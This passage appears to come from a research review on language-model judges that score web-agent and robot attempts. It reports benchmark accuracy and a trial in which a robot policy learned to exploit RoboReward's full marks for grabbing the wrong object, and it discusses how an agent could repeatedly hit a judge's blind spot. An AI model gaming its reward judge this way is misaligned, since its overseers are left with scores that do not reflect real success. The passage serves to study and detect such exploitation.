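Verdicts on single attempts are also common for agents that operate a web browser. For *AgentRewardBench* (2025), experts reviewed 1,302 recorded attempts by such agents, and 12 language-model judges assessed the same attempts. No judge was best on all five benchmarks that supplied the tasks. The rule-based checks built into those benchmarks also tended to miss successes that the experts recognised. So on the web, as in Meta-World, a programmed check can be wrong, and a judge that disagrees with it may be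 right. These results do not show how well the same models would compare two attempts, since a judge that approves too many failures could still put most pairs in the right order.

### When an agent trains against the judge

The failures in these benchmarks come from random actions, shortened or rewound videos, changed instructions, and robots attempting a different task. None comes from an agent trained for hours to get a high score from the judge being tested.

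A benchmark gives very little weight to a rare mistake. Suppose one recorded failure in a thousand shows the gripper hovering at an angle that the judge labels a success. Correcting this mistake would raise the judge's accuracy on failures by a tenth of a percentage point. But an agent that finds the angle can return to it in every attempt, and the judge will then be wrong nearly every time.

A trial by Liang and colleagues suggests how much judges' results on recordings can differ from their results in training. They tested how well judges detected failures in 100 recordings from a Franka arm. On the F1 score, which combines missed failures and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, Robometer scored 0.81 and RoboReward-4B scored 0.74. They then used each judge to improve a policy on the same type of robot. The policy's success rate at putting a bowl on a table rose from 20% to 85% with Robometer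 and to 55% with RoboReward. On a two-step task with a pot and its lid, it rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer and did not improve with RoboReward.

A modest difference on recordings became a large one in training. Liang and colleagues found that this happened because RoboReward often gave full marks when the robot picked up the wrong object. Full marks also ended the attempt, so the robot stopped there and learned to repeat the mistake.

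Robometer's resistance to being exploited is less certain than the result suggests. The training lasted only about 40 minutes and started from a policy that already succeeded one time in five, so the policy had little opportunity to find errors in Robometer's scores. In VLMeg's trial, agents trained from scratch with Robometer for 300,000 steps did much worse than VLMeg's agents. The Robometer agents may have exploited errors in its scores, or they may never have come close enough to the object to earn a useful score.

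Researchers could use a simulator to distinguish between these explanations. They would record agents at several points during training against a judge and compare the judge's scores with the true outcomes at each point. If the scores keep rising while true success does not, the agent has found a mistake in the judge's scoring. If both stay low, the agent has not yet found either a way to succeed or a mistake to exploit.
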